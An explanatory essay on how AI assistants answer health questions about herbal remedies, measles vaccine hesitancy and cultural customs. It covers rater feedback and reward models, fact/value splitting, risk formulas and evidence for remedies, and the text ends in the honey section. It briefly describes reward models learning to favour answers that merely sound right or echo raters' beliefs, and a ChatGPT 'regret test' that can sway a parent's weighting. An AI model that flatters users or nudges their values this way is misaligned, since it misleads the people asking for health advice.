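# Traditional medicine, vaccine hesitancy and cultural health beliefs in AI health answers

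## The cases, and how AI assistants learn to answer them

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the health questions they used to ask a search engine or a relative. Some of these questions concern herbal remedies, vaccines they distrust, or family customs around birth and illness. Evidence can settle part of such a question, such as whether a plant lowers a fever, but not how much it should matter to a mother that her own mother did things a certain way. Developers shape their assistants partly through human judgements of the answers, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts for which part of an answer.

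Here are four questions of the kind that a user might type:

- *My daughter is three and has had a fever since last night. My grandmother gives bitter-leaf tea for this. How much should she drink?*
- *I've put off my son's measles vaccine because I don't trust the people pushing it. Can it wait until he starts school?*
- *My mother-in-law wants to put kajal, the black eyeliner, on my newborn's eyes, as she did with all her children. Is that all right?*
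- *I gave birth nine days ago and my family says I have to rest indoors for a month. Do I?*

### Traditional medicine, vaccine hesitancy and cultural health beliefs

Traditional medicine is health knowledge and practice that grew out of a community's own history. The glossary of the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Draft Global Traditional Medicine Strategy* (2024) defines it as all the knowledge, skills and practices that different cultures have drawn from their own ideas and experience, along with scientific and professional expertise. These are used to diagnose, prevent and treat illness and to promote health. An older WHO definition, quoted in *Local experience of using traditional medicine in northern Rwanda*, included the phrase "whether explicable or not". Neither definition requires effectiveness, so a remedy can be called traditional because of its origin, whether or not it works.

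WHO distinguishes codified systems of medicine, which are written down, from non-codified ones. Ayurveda in India and traditional Chinese medicine are codified, with classical texts and schools that teach them. Non-codified medicine passes by word of mouth and, according to South Centre's *Protection and Promotion of Traditional Medicine* (2002), generally stays within a limited circle such as one indigenous or rural community. A grandmother's tea, made to her own measure, is usually non-codified. The distinction matters because a language model learns from text, and its training material probably contains a great deal about ginseng and very little about how one village prepares a leaf. WHO's *Draft global traditional medicine strategy (2025–2034)* (2024), the later version that went to the agency's Executive Board, asks member states to explore research approaches for non-codified medicine,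 which suggests that researchers don't yet have a settled method for studying it.

Complementary medicine is a looser term. In some countries it means traditional medicine adopted from elsewhere and adapted, and in others it means any supporting practice that belongs to neither the local tradition nor conventional care. Acupuncture, for example, is traditional in China but complementary in Canada. Integrative medicine combines traditional or complementary medicine with biomedicine, the drugs, surgery and radiation used in ordinary hospitals. In June 2024, WHO's draft definition described integrative medicine as "evidence-informed" and as a "respectful" combination. By December, WHO had changed "evidence-informed" to "evidence-based" and removed "respectful".

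The change bears on an ongoing dispute. Member states adopted the strategy on 26 May 2025, and WHO's *Traditional medicine takes centre stage* (2025) describes all of their statements as positive and supportive. *WHO's Big Push to Integrate Traditional Medicine into Global Healthcare Framework* (Shetty, 2025) reports more disagreement. Poland, speaking for the European Union, urged WHO to be firm against harmful practices that pass as alternative medicine. Medicus Mundi International, a civil-society network, objected that demanding scientific validation risks displacing practices rooted in land, culture and spirituality. An assistant that answers the question about the tea has to take some position in this dispute, even if its developer never meant it to.

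Vaccine hesitancy means delaying, doubting or refusing a vaccine that is available. In *Vaccine hesitancy* (2015), a working group of SAGE, the expert body that advises WHO on immunisation, defined it slightly more narrowly as "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccination despite availability of vaccination services". That definition describes behaviour, but the group's earlier paper, *What influences vaccine acceptance* (2013), also counted people who accept every vaccine and still worry. The word "doubt" covers them. The group listed confidence, complacency and convenience among the influences on hesitancy. Convenience fits awkwardly, since a parent who cannot get to a clinic is hardly hesitant by this definition. The parent who distrusts whoever is "pushing" the measles vaccine plainly lacks confidence. The group also stressed that hesitancy varies with time, place and vaccine, so this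 parent may have accepted every other injection on the schedule.

A cultural health belief is a belief about the cause, prevention or treatment of illness that a person holds as a member of a community. Examples include the idea that cold can enter a woman's body after childbirth and the idea, fairly common in Europe, that going out with wet hair causes a cold. Some of these beliefs are true, some are false, and many serve purposes besides predicting what will make someone ill. The Rwandan study cites earlier research which found that traditional medicine fitted people's religious and social values and gave meaning to illness and suffering. The same research found that people trusted healers recommended by elders, friends and family. A correction from a stranger or a program has to compete with those values and that trust.

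### How many people this concerns

Nobody has a good count of the people who use traditional medicine. UN News' *Traditional medicine use is now a global reality* (2025) reports that Shyama Kuruvilla, who directs WHO's Global Traditional Medicine Centre, told journalists in December 2025 that the vast majority of member states put use at 40 to 90 per cent of their populations. Shetty puts the number of countries where people use it at over 170 of WHO's 194 member states. WHO's most recent survey ran from April 2023 to March 2024, and 106 member states, a little over half, completed it, according to the overview page of WHO's global report for 2024. These are governments' answers to a questionnaire, and a government can report that its people use traditional medicine without having counted them.

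An older and more widely circulated claim is that 80 per cent of people in Africa and Asia, or sometimes in the whole world, rely on traditional medicine for their primary care. In *Do 80% of South Africans regularly consult traditional healers?*, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check traced the number from a 2008 WHO fact sheet through several earlier WHO documents to a 1983 book chapter by Robert Bannerman, who had once managed the agency's traditional medicine programme. Bannerman wrote that healers, herbalists and midwives serve "disadvantaged groups that total about 80% of the world's population" and that lack easy access to permanent health care. He gave no data or reference. His 80 per cent were people whom ordinary health services did not reach, and he did not estimate how many of them went to a healer. Later documents presented his figure as the share of people who use traditional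 medicine, and Shetty's 2025 article still repeats "more than 80%" without a source.

Household surveys give far lower numbers. Oyebode, Kandala and colleagues (2016), in *Use of traditional medicine in middle-income countries*, analysed interviews with 35,334 adults in six countries between 2007 and 2010. The share who had consulted a traditional practitioner in the previous twelve months was 19.0 per cent in India, 9.4 per cent in China, and below 2 per cent in each of Ghana, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. Oyebode and colleagues conclude that trying to harness traditional medicine for public health may be unnecessary and "perhaps futile".

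That conclusion goes further than the data support. The interviewers asked which health care providers people had visited, which would miss home remedies such as a tea brewed by a grandmother. Results vary between studies that use different questions. The Rwandan paper cites a range from 4.6 to 94 per cent across settings in sub-Saharan Africa, and *Patterns of traditional medicine use for the treatment of hypertension* (2025) reports high use among people in poorer countries who are treating high blood pressure, diabetes or high cholesterol. It also matters whether people use a remedy alongside effective treatment or in place of it, which is called substitution. Africa Check cites a South African study in which more than half of those who had seen a traditional healer in the past month had also used conventional services. A single figure for "use" doesn't distinguish people who also go to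 a clinic from those who never do.

The figures for chatbots are newer and more reliable, at least for the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32 per cent had used AI tools for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. A separate KFF poll (2026) in May found that 29 per cent did so at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in June 2024. Most users in the earlier poll wanted a quick answer, but 19 per cent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18 per cent the lack of a regular provider or of an appointment. Kuruvilla explains the use of traditional medicine in much the same way, saying that it is often the closest or only care people have. Of those who asked a chatbot about physical health, 58 per cent later followed up with a doctor or other provider,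 and many of the rest may have sought no further advice.

None of this shows how many people ask about herbs, vaccines or customs, because KFF's published categories are broader (symptoms, test results, treatment options). KFF also reports that people who use AI or social media for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. A poll cannot show whether those sources led people to believe the claims or people who already doubted vaccines turned to those sources, and the two explanations would need different remedies.

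### How human ratings shape an answer

A developer first trains a language model to predict how a text continues, using an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue a herbalist's leaflet about as fluently as a paediatric guideline. This training does little to determine which of the two it should sound like when a parent asks about a fever.

Further training does that. First the model learns to imitate sample answers that people have written or selected. Then it produces two answers to the same question and a human rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, the scores of answers A and B relate to the raters' choices like this:

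P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split; if A's score is higher by about 1.4, it predicts that four raters in five will choose A. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher scores, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour so that it does not produce strange text that happens to score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Every version trains the assistant towards somebody's idea of a better answer, but some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and many now have another AI model do part of the rating according to written principles.

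A rater's single choice combines judgments about accuracy, length, tone and whether the answer was disrespectful about the grandmother. Few raters can check a claim about an unfamiliar plant in the time they have, so they may prefer an answer that sounds right, or agrees with what they already believed, to one that is right. The reward model learns that preference along with the others.

Averaging raters' preferences can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose that a hundred people compare two answers to the question about the month indoors. Answer A treats the custom as optional and doesn't discuss it further, while answer B starts from the custom and works within it. Seventy of the raters come from families without the custom, and 56 of them prefer A. Thirty come from families that keep it, and only 3 of those prefer A. A wins by 59 to 41, a lead of about 0.36 in the formula above.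 The assistant will lean towards A for everyone, including the new mother from a community in which nine people out of ten preferred B. A hundred raters who were all mildly torn between the two answers could have produced the same 59 to 41 split, and the reward model would have learned the same thing. The outcome also depends on who is recruited. With fifty raters from each background and the same preferences within each group, B wins by 55 to 45.

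A diverse feedback panel is an attempt to fix this. The developer recruits people missing from the usual pool of raters and records who gave which judgement. Recruitment alone does not help much, because a developer who brings in the thirty and then averages the judgements gets the same result as in the example. The panel should also provide pluralistic feedback, meaning human judgements that keep disagreements between groups visible. A developer who can see a disagreement that averaging would hide might have the assistant describe both views, ask the user which customs matter to her, or answer differently in different communities.

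Such a panel needs a limit, and the common rule is to use panels for questions of value and evidence for questions of fact. People from many backgrounds should influence how an assistant speaks about a custom, which risks it mentions and how far it defers to a family's wishes, but they should have no vote on whether a vaccine prevents measles. If nine in ten raters wrongly believe that a tea cures an infection, an assistant that has learned to agree with them will mislead the people the panel was supposed to serve.

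This rule is hard to apply to the four questions. How much tea a child can safely drink is a factual matter, but there may be almost no published evidence on it if nobody has written down the recipe, let alone run a trial. Under the rule, the people who know what goes into the tea would be consulted only on questions of value. The parent who has put off the measles vaccine may distrust the institutions that gather and summarise the evidence, so an answer that relies on their authority depends on the very trust that is in dispute. The eye cosmetic and the month indoors can each involve both a health claim and a tie to the family, and people can easily hear a comment on the claim as a judgement of the family. How strong the evidence must be before an assistant tells a parent to stop doing something depends partly on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do, and people weigh those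 harms differently. Even a developer who fully accepts the rule has to apply it to ratings in which each click already combines judgements of fact and value.

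## Telling factual claims from value questions in a health question

A developer can make the rule easier to apply by splitting a question into parts before anyone rates an answer to it. The parent who distrusts the people pushing the measles vaccine might ask simply: *Should I delay my child's measles vaccine?* That question contains at least five others:

1. Does the vaccine work?
2. What harm can measles and the vaccine do, and how likely is each harm?
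3. How much risk is acceptable, and to whom?
4. What does the choice mean to the family?
5. Whom should the parent believe?

Evidence can settle the first two questions, at least in principle, but can only inform the next two. Whom to believe is partly a factual question and partly a value question. Anyone can check how often a source has been right, but people differ over how much an old failure should count against it.

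### The five parts

Whether the measles vaccine works is the easiest part. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives protection as 97 per cent after two doses (range 67 to 100) and 93 per cent after one (range 39 to 100) in *Measles Vaccine Recommendations*. A review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, found 96 per cent after two doses and 95 per cent after one, according to the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills. The child's age matters more than the choice of source. Healio's *Measles Vaccines* gives 77 per cent for a single dose at 9 to 11 months and 92 per cent from 12 months. The CDC figures describe protection "if you are exposed to the virus", as CDC's *Questions About Measles* puts it, and how likely a child is to be exposed is a separate fact.

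About 1 in 5 unvaccinated Americans who catch measles go to hospital, about 1 in 20 infected children get pneumonia, and up to 3 in 1,000 die, according to KSL's *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (2026). A fatal brain disease also appears years later in 7 to 11 of every 100,000 people infected, according to Live Science's *US could lose its measles elimination status within months, experts say* (2025). The outbreaks of 2026 are roughly in line with these figures. *US loses its 'measles elimination status' after more than 25 years* (Chatlani, 2026) reports 5,412 confirmed cases by 12 November, 11 per cent of which led to a hospital stay. CDC had confirmed six deaths by then, while HealthDay's *After 26 Years, U.S. Loses Its Measles Elimination Status, Report Says* (2026) puts the number at 10 or more. That makes between one and two deaths per 1,000 confirmed cases, and probably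 fewer per infection, since many cases are never officially counted. For the vaccine, Healio lists fever after fewer than 15 per cent of vaccinations, passing rashes after 5 per cent, and febrile seizures (fits brought on by fever) after about 2 doses in 10,000.

People can agree on the size of a risk and still give different advice. Doctors can give the first dose as MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) with a separate chickenpox injection, or as MMRV, which combines all four. Healio reports 2.2 seizures per 10,000 doses for the separate injections and 5.8 for the combined one, or roughly one extra seizure for every 2,800 children. In September 2025 the committee that advises CDC recommended against MMRV for the first dose. *Communicating About Measles Vaccination (MMR and MMRV)*, from the Public Health Communications Collaborative, explains that the American Academy of Pediatrics leaves the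 choice to families. The Collaborative criticizes the committee for acting "without scientific evidence" but acknowledges that the combined vaccine carries a slightly higher risk. The committee and the Academy seem to disagree about whether avoiding one injection is worth one extra seizure per 2,800 children, and another trial would not settle that. CDC recommends the separate injections but allows MMRV where parents prefer it.

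Parents seldom say what the choice means to their family, so it is easy to miss. Putting off the vaccine may help them avoid conflict with a partner, or show the clinic that the decision belongs to them. An assistant can't look this up, but it can ask. Sometimes the answer includes another factual claim, such as that a toddler's body is too small for three vaccines at once, and then the evidence is relevant again.

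American parents now have more difficulty knowing whom to believe. In November 2025 CDC removed from its website a statement that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. The new text, quoted in Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025), described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled the possibility out. The experts in Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* condemned the change. CDC still recommended the measles vaccine and put its effectiveness at 97 per cent. Because CDC's website is wrong about autism but right about measles, an assistant has to judge each claim separately and treat the institution's record as one piece of evidence among others.

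### The decision in numbers

Let p be the chance that the child catches measles if he stays unvaccinated, and E the vaccine's effectiveness. Let M be the weight the parent gives to the harm from a case of measles, and V the weight she gives to the harm from vaccination. Without the vaccine the expected harm is p × M. With it, the expected harm is V, plus p × (1 − E) × M for the infections that the vaccine fails to prevent. Vaccinating is better when the harm without the vaccine is greater than the harm with it, which simplifies to:

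p × E × M > V

Economists who model vaccination make much the same comparison. *Simple economics of vaccination*, for example, compares the cost of infection, multiplied by its probability, with the cost of the vaccine.

Suppose, for illustration, that M is 1,000 and V is 1, meaning that a parent minds a case of measles a thousand times as much as an average vaccination, which usually involves a sore arm or less. With two doses, E is 0.97, so the threshold for p is 1/970, or about 0.001. Another parent may agree on every fact but weigh harm from her own action ten times as heavily. Her V is 10, so her threshold is about 0.01. The parents' values change the threshold, but not p or E.

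M and V depend on facts as well as values. M is the average badness of the possible outcomes of measles, weighted by their probability. If researchers found that measles caused pneumonia twice as often as they had thought, M would rise for every parent who minds pneumonia, whatever her other values. Under the rule, a feedback panel could help decide how bad pneumonia is compared with a night of fever, but not how often either occurs.

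We can make a crude estimate of p for the United States. Chatlani reports 3,134 cases among people under 19 by mid-November 2026, and 96 per cent of cases at all ages were in unvaccinated people, so about 3,000 unvaccinated children and teenagers had measles. KSL reports that about 280,000 kindergartners were not fully vaccinated. If every year group had a gap of that size, about 5.3 million young people would be at risk, and p for the year so far would be roughly 0.0006. This could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it leaves out most babies too young for the vaccine and all unreported cases. The risk also varies widely by place and year. Fox 32 Chicago's *How many measles cases are in your state?* (2026) reports 1,529 cases in Pennsylvania in 2026, up from 16 the year before. CNN's *Measles cases surge to record high since disease was declared eliminated* (2025) reports that, as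 of mid-2025, a single Texas county had over 400 of the country's 1,277 cases. Nearly a quarter of kindergartners there lacked the required vaccine. For a child in such a place, p can exceed 0.01, far above the national average.

The parent in the example wants to wait until school, which would leave a boy due his first dose at 15 months exposed for nearly four years. At the 2026 rate, his chance of infection in that time is a little above 0.002. One dose is 93 per cent effective, so the threshold for a parent with V = 1 is about 0.0011. The boy's risk is above that, so she should vaccinate now. A parent with V = 10 seems to have a reason to wait, but only if she means never to vaccinate. If the boy will have the vaccine at five anyway, waiting only delays its side effects. Unless the vaccine is gentler on older children, V weighs equally on both choices and cancels, and waiting brings no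 benefit to offset the extra years of risk. A heavy weight on harm from acting can therefore be a reason to refuse a vaccine, but hardly a reason to postpone it. If a parent thinks older children tolerate the vaccine better, that is a factual claim, which an assistant can check. If she is waiting to learn something that would change her mind, the assistant can ask what that would be.

It is not obvious whether giving a death from a vaccine ten times the weight of a death from disease is a value to respect or a mistake to correct. Ritov and Baron (1990) argue in *Reluctance to vaccinate* that it is a mistake. They asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it completely but kills some children. The students named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Someone who counted all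 deaths alike would accept 9 in 10,000. Only 9 per cent of the students went that high, while 57 per cent gave answers from 1 to 8 and 23 per cent answered zero. An answer of 5 implies that a death from the vaccine counts twice as much as a death from the disease, and an answer of 1 implies that it counts ten times as much. An answer of zero implies that no rate of disease could justify a vaccine with any fatal risk.

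Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from not acting to equal or smaller harm from acting. They point out that any child who didn't know which group he would fall into would choose the lower risk. In their view, a parent who declines the vaccine because she would feel more regret after a death from it is being a little selfish. They say the opposing argument assumes its conclusion, because it rests on the intuition that killing is worse than letting die.

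Their results suggest, though, that many students had a moral reason and were not just confused. When the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 per cent accepted the maximum risk. Some students apparently objected to sacrificing one child for another. That objection has some force against a compulsory programme but much less when a parent decides for one child, since the same child faces both risks. An assistant can point this out and let the parent decide how much it matters. Real parents do seem to differ in this way. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Those who objected to the vaccine showed stronger omission bias, according to MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015), though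 some may have decided first and found their reasons afterwards.

Pointing out a fact can turn into influencing how much someone cares about each outcome. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, describes an informal test at the University of Pennsylvania in which staff asked ChatGPT how to persuade a sceptical relative. One of its suggestions was that "doing nothing isn't choosing zero risk", which is true and useful. Another was a "regret test", in which a parent imagines a sore arm after the vaccine, then serious illness after going without. This compares the usual result of one choice with a rare result of the other. ChatGPT did mention that the illness was less likely, but a parent can do the test without estimating how likely it is.

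### Risk to other people

So far, the formula counts only the parent's own child. One person with measles can infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and outbreaks die out only when more than 95 per cent of people are immune, according to KFF's *Measles Elimination Status* (2025). Babies depend on other people's immunity because they normally get their first dose at 12 months or later. CDC's *Measles Vaccination* recommends doses at 6 to 11 months only before travel or, if health authorities advise it, in an outbreak.

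To include other people, let n be the number of others whom an infected child would infect, and k the weight the parent gives to harm to one of them, compared with the same harm to her own child:

p × E × M × (1 + k × n) > V

If n is 1 and k is one half, the first parent's threshold falls from about 0.001 to 0.0007, and the second's from 0.01 to 0.007. Epidemiologists can estimate n, but k is a value judgment. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* places free riding between the two calculations, where the burden of vaccination on a person is greater than his own benefit but smaller than the benefit to everyone together. Parents can give weight to other people only if they know their choice affects them. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* used a survey of 1,015 parents about a campaign during an outbreak without visible illness. The model that best fitted their answers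 assumed that only some of them understood that the campaign protected other people. So an assistant that mentions the baby next door supplies a missing fact, even if it leaves k to the parent.

The acceptable level of risk, k, is an unusual personal value because the baby's parents also have an interest in it. The newborn's mother can decide, within limits, how much risk from kajal she will accept, but a parent who postpones a measles vaccine also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

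Doctors disagree about weights as well. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. The models answered each case ten times, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Chandak and colleagues warn that one widely used model could spread its priorities to patients on a large scale. They chose hard cases, so their results aren't evidence that doctors are split over measles vaccines. But the study suggests that when an assistant recommends one option by default in a real dilemma, it has fixed the equivalents of M, V and k for everyone who asks.

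### Inductive risk

All this assumes that someone can establish the facts first and bring in values afterwards. Philosophers of science call the corresponding view the value-free ideal. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes this ideal as letting outside values influence what scientists study but not how they assess the evidence.

The best-known objection comes from Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of accepting a false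 hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

Consider the bitter-leaf tea. Let q be the probability that the tea, as this grandmother makes it, is safe for a three-year-old. Let a be the cost of wrongly calling it safe and b the cost of wrongly calling it unsafe. The expected cost of the verdict "safe" is (1 − q) × a, and the expected cost of "unsafe" is q × b, so an assistant should call the tea safe only when:

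q > a / (a + b)

If a is 9 and b is 1, q has to exceed 0.9. Someone else may think a false warning does real damage too, because it insults the grandmother and teaches the family to keep quiet about remedies at the clinic. If he keeps a at 9 but sets b at 3, his threshold is 0.75. If q is 0.8, the two people will reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, though they agree on q.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. If tests give a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, that probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. A single decision to accept or reject the batch would therefore be wrong for either the vet or the physician. The scientist should report the probability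 and let each of them decide based on their own stakes. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to report a probability of 0.8 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of such probabilities and that the difficulties of his own view "may be fatal". Philosophers still disagree about which of them was right.

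In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gives two reasons why reporting probabilities does not keep values out of science. The first is that people act on what scientists affirm, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors. The second is that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have examined the same liver slides from that study at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last count, seven pathologists convened at the request of the paper industry settled disagreements by majority vote, and Maine then relaxed its dioxin limits. Classifying every borderline growth as harmless risks too little regulation, while classifying them all as cancer risks too much. Anyone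 who quotes a risk from such a study passes on these decisions without seeing them.

Both points apply to AI assistants. A parent who asks whether a tea is safe and is told the probability is 0.8 will probably ask again, and nobody has a well-founded probability for a family recipe. Jeffrey's scientist publishes one result for everyone, though Jeffrey allowed that a scientist might instead make a separate decision for each use. An assistant is better placed to do that because it answers one user at a time about a particular case, such as a three-year-old with a fever. It can state what the evidence supports and then give a verdict for that case.

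Inductive risk blurs the line between fact and value much more in some cases than in others. When q is 0.8, the verdict "safe" holds only if a is less than four times b, so people with different values will often disagree. When q is 0.999, the verdict holds until a is 999 times b. Douglas likewise argues that the consequences of error hardly matter where there is virtually no chance of error. People's values can decide how much evidence is enough, but Douglas, following Hempel, insists that wanting something to be true is never evidence that it is.

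The formula also shows the problem with the CDC text on autism. No study can rule out every possible effect, so demanding that studies do so amounts to setting the threshold at 1. The fraction a / (a + b) equals 1 only when b is zero, which would mean that wrongly casting doubt on a vaccine does no harm. That is clearly false in a year with more than 5,000 measles cases.

### Words and outcomes that carry values

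Many ordinary health words, most clearly "safe", combine a fact with a value judgment. Regulators assume that no dose of radiation, or of a chemical that damages DNA, is free of risk. Douglas reports that regulators in the United States set the acceptable lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 1,000,000. Scientists estimate the risk, but someone has to decide whether it is low enough. An assistant can separate the estimate from the judgment by giving the seizure rate for the measles vaccine and then adding that doctors consider the benefit well worth the risk.

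"Natural" describes where something comes from and usually expresses approval. It also suggests that the thing is gentle, which is a factual claim and often false, as with the measles virus. Someone who prefers plant remedies because they connect her to her grandmother has made no mistake, so an assistant has nothing to correct unless she also concludes that the dose doesn't matter.

Saying that a remedy "works" means little until someone names an outcome. The bitter-leaf tea might comfort the child, get her to drink, lower her temperature or cure the infection behind the fever, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Choosing which outcomes to measure is partly a value judgement, and it can limit what a study finds. When regulators set limits on chemicals, they long treated cancer as the harm to watch for because they believed it appeared at lower doses than any other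 harm. If some chemical caused another harm at a lower dose, even a careful study of cancer would have missed it. A study of the month indoors that counted only infections would similarly miss any benefit to a new mother from having relatives cook and hold the baby. Women who keep the custom know what else to measure, so a diverse panel can improve the factual side of an answer by naming outcomes that researchers overlooked, without voting on the results.

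The line is hardest to draw for claims in a tradition's own terms, such as that a remedy restores balance or that cold has entered the body. Sometimes these claims can be restated in terms that can be tested. If "cold enters after childbirth" means that women who go out early will have aching joints in later life, researchers can compare women who went out with women who stayed in. "The tea restores her balance" may mean that a child will sleep and eat again, which her family can observe. It may also be the tradition's way of describing recovery, without predicting anything, and then an assistant would be wrong to call it either false or proven. Only someone who knows the tradition can tell which meaning is intended, so the people consulted about values under the rule also have to help state the factual question before anyone can test it. But if a family takes "balance" to mean that a child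 with a high fever needs no other treatment, they are predicting what will happen to her, and evidence bears on that prediction whatever words they use.

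## Judging whether a traditional remedy works and is safe

Families usually defend a remedy by pointing to how long it has been used. "My grandmother gave it to all of us" is evidence, because it reports many past uses. The strength of that evidence depends on what the remedy is supposed to do and how soon.

### What long use can show

Long use of a remedy readily reveals effects that are quick, large and frequent. If a plant loosens the bowels, numbs a sore gum or makes people vomit within the hour, people can connect cause and effect after a few uses. Families will also stop using a leaf that makes most children violently ill by evening. A long history of use therefore gives some assurance that the usual dose, prepared in the usual way, does not cause rapid poisoning.

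Experience with a remedy shows much less about whether it works when the illness passes on its own. Suppose that 90 in 100 children with a cold recover within ten days without treatment. A grandmother who gives 50 of them a tea that has no effect will see about 45 recover. If the tea raised the recovery rate to 95 per cent, she would see 47 or 48 recover, and nobody could notice that difference from memory. People also tend to take a remedy when their symptoms are at their worst, so they usually feel better soon afterwards whatever they took.

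Researchers address this by using a comparison group. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign children at random to get the tea or not, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. If possible, the other children get a drink that looks and tastes the same, so that parents' hopes don't affect their reports. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 435 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 90 to 95 per cent. No family sees that many children, and families have no untreated group for comparison.

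Rare harm escapes notice for a different reason. Let h be the chance of serious harm each time someone takes a remedy. The chance that n separate uses pass without any harm is:

(1 − h)^n

If a remedy seriously harms a fraction h of the people who take it, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − h)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once h is larger than about 3/n. A family that has given a tea 300 times without trouble can therefore rule out a serious harm to more than about 1 child in 100, and a village with 3,000 uses can rule out more than about 1 in 1,000. Neither could rule out a harm as rare as the febrile seizures that follow about 2 in 10,000 doses of measles vaccine. The calculation also assumes that people would recognise the harm. If a herb damages a patient's kidneys and she falls ill two years later, her family has little reason to suspect it.

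If 300 people in a trial take a remedy that seriously harms 1 user in 200, the same formula gives about a one in five chance that none of them will be seriously harmed. Researchers mostly find rare and slow-developing harms in other ways, such as through doctors' reports of unusual cases or cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years.

### Four states of evidence

The evidence about a remedy for a particular complaint can be in four states:

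- **Shown to work.** Good studies found a benefit large enough to matter.
- **Shown not to work.** Good studies ruled out such a benefit.
- **Untested.** Nobody has studied the remedy, or the studies were too small or too poor to tell.
- **Shown to harm.** Studies or well-investigated cases tied it to an injury.

Harm can go together with any of the other three, because an effective remedy may also injure some of its users.

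People often confuse remedies that don't work with remedies that nobody has tested properly. Suppose parents consider a cough remedy worth giving if it helps at least 10 more children in 100 than no treatment would. In a large trial, the estimated benefit is 2 more children in 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 3 fewer to 7 more. This interval excludes the benefit the parents wanted. A small trial gives the same estimate, but with an interval from 20 fewer to 24 more. The remedy might be excellent or quite harmful, so for practical purposes it is still untested. A journalist could truthfully write that either trial "found no significant benefit".

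The threshold of 10 is a value judgement, and deciding how sure to be that a remedy meets it is again a problem of inductive risk. But once people have chosen a threshold, the data determine which of these states the remedy is in.

"There is no evidence that it works" is true both of a remedy that failed a large trial and of one that nobody has studied, but most listeners take it to mean that the remedy is useless. A mother who hears this about her family's tea, and then learns that no one has ever tested it, has reason to think the speaker exaggerated. She may then discount the same sentence when it describes a cancer "cure" that failed a proper trial. Saying either "nobody has tested this" or "researchers tested this and it did not help" makes clear which case applies and is hardly longer.

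Ginkgo is an example of a remedy shown not to work for one purpose, preventing dementia. Many people take extracts of its leaves to protect their memory. But a large American trial that followed older people for years found that dementia was about as common among those who took ginkgo as among those who took a placebo. This result doesn't show whether ginkgo helps with other complaints.

Untested remedies are far more common. Wong, Ahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Policy Implications of WHO's Global Traditional Medicine Strategy 2025–2034* that 101 of the 106 countries in WHO's latest survey named a lack of research data as a key barrier to developing the field. A plant that one village prepares in its own way is probably untested unless someone can point to a study.

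### Honey, artemisinin, aristolochic acid and St John's wort

Reasonable evidence supports honey for a child's cough. In several randomised trials, parents gave children with colds a spoonful of honey at bedtime and scored the cough the next morning. On average, children who had honey coughed less and slept better than children who had nothing, and did about as well as children who took a common cough medicine. The benefit is modest. Most trials lasted only a night or a few days, and parents who gave nothing knew it, which may have affected their scores.

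Whether honey is safe for a child's cough depends almost entirely on the child's age. Honey sometimes contains spores of the bacterium that causes botulism. Older children and adults pass them harmlessly, but in a baby's gut the spores can grow and release a toxin that weakens or paralyses muscles, including those used for breathing. Doctors therefore advise against any honey before 12 months. People have eaten honey for thousands of years, yet doctors first described infant botulism only in the 1970s. People can use a remedy for a long time without noticing a harm like this, which is rare and can begin weeks after a baby eats the honey.

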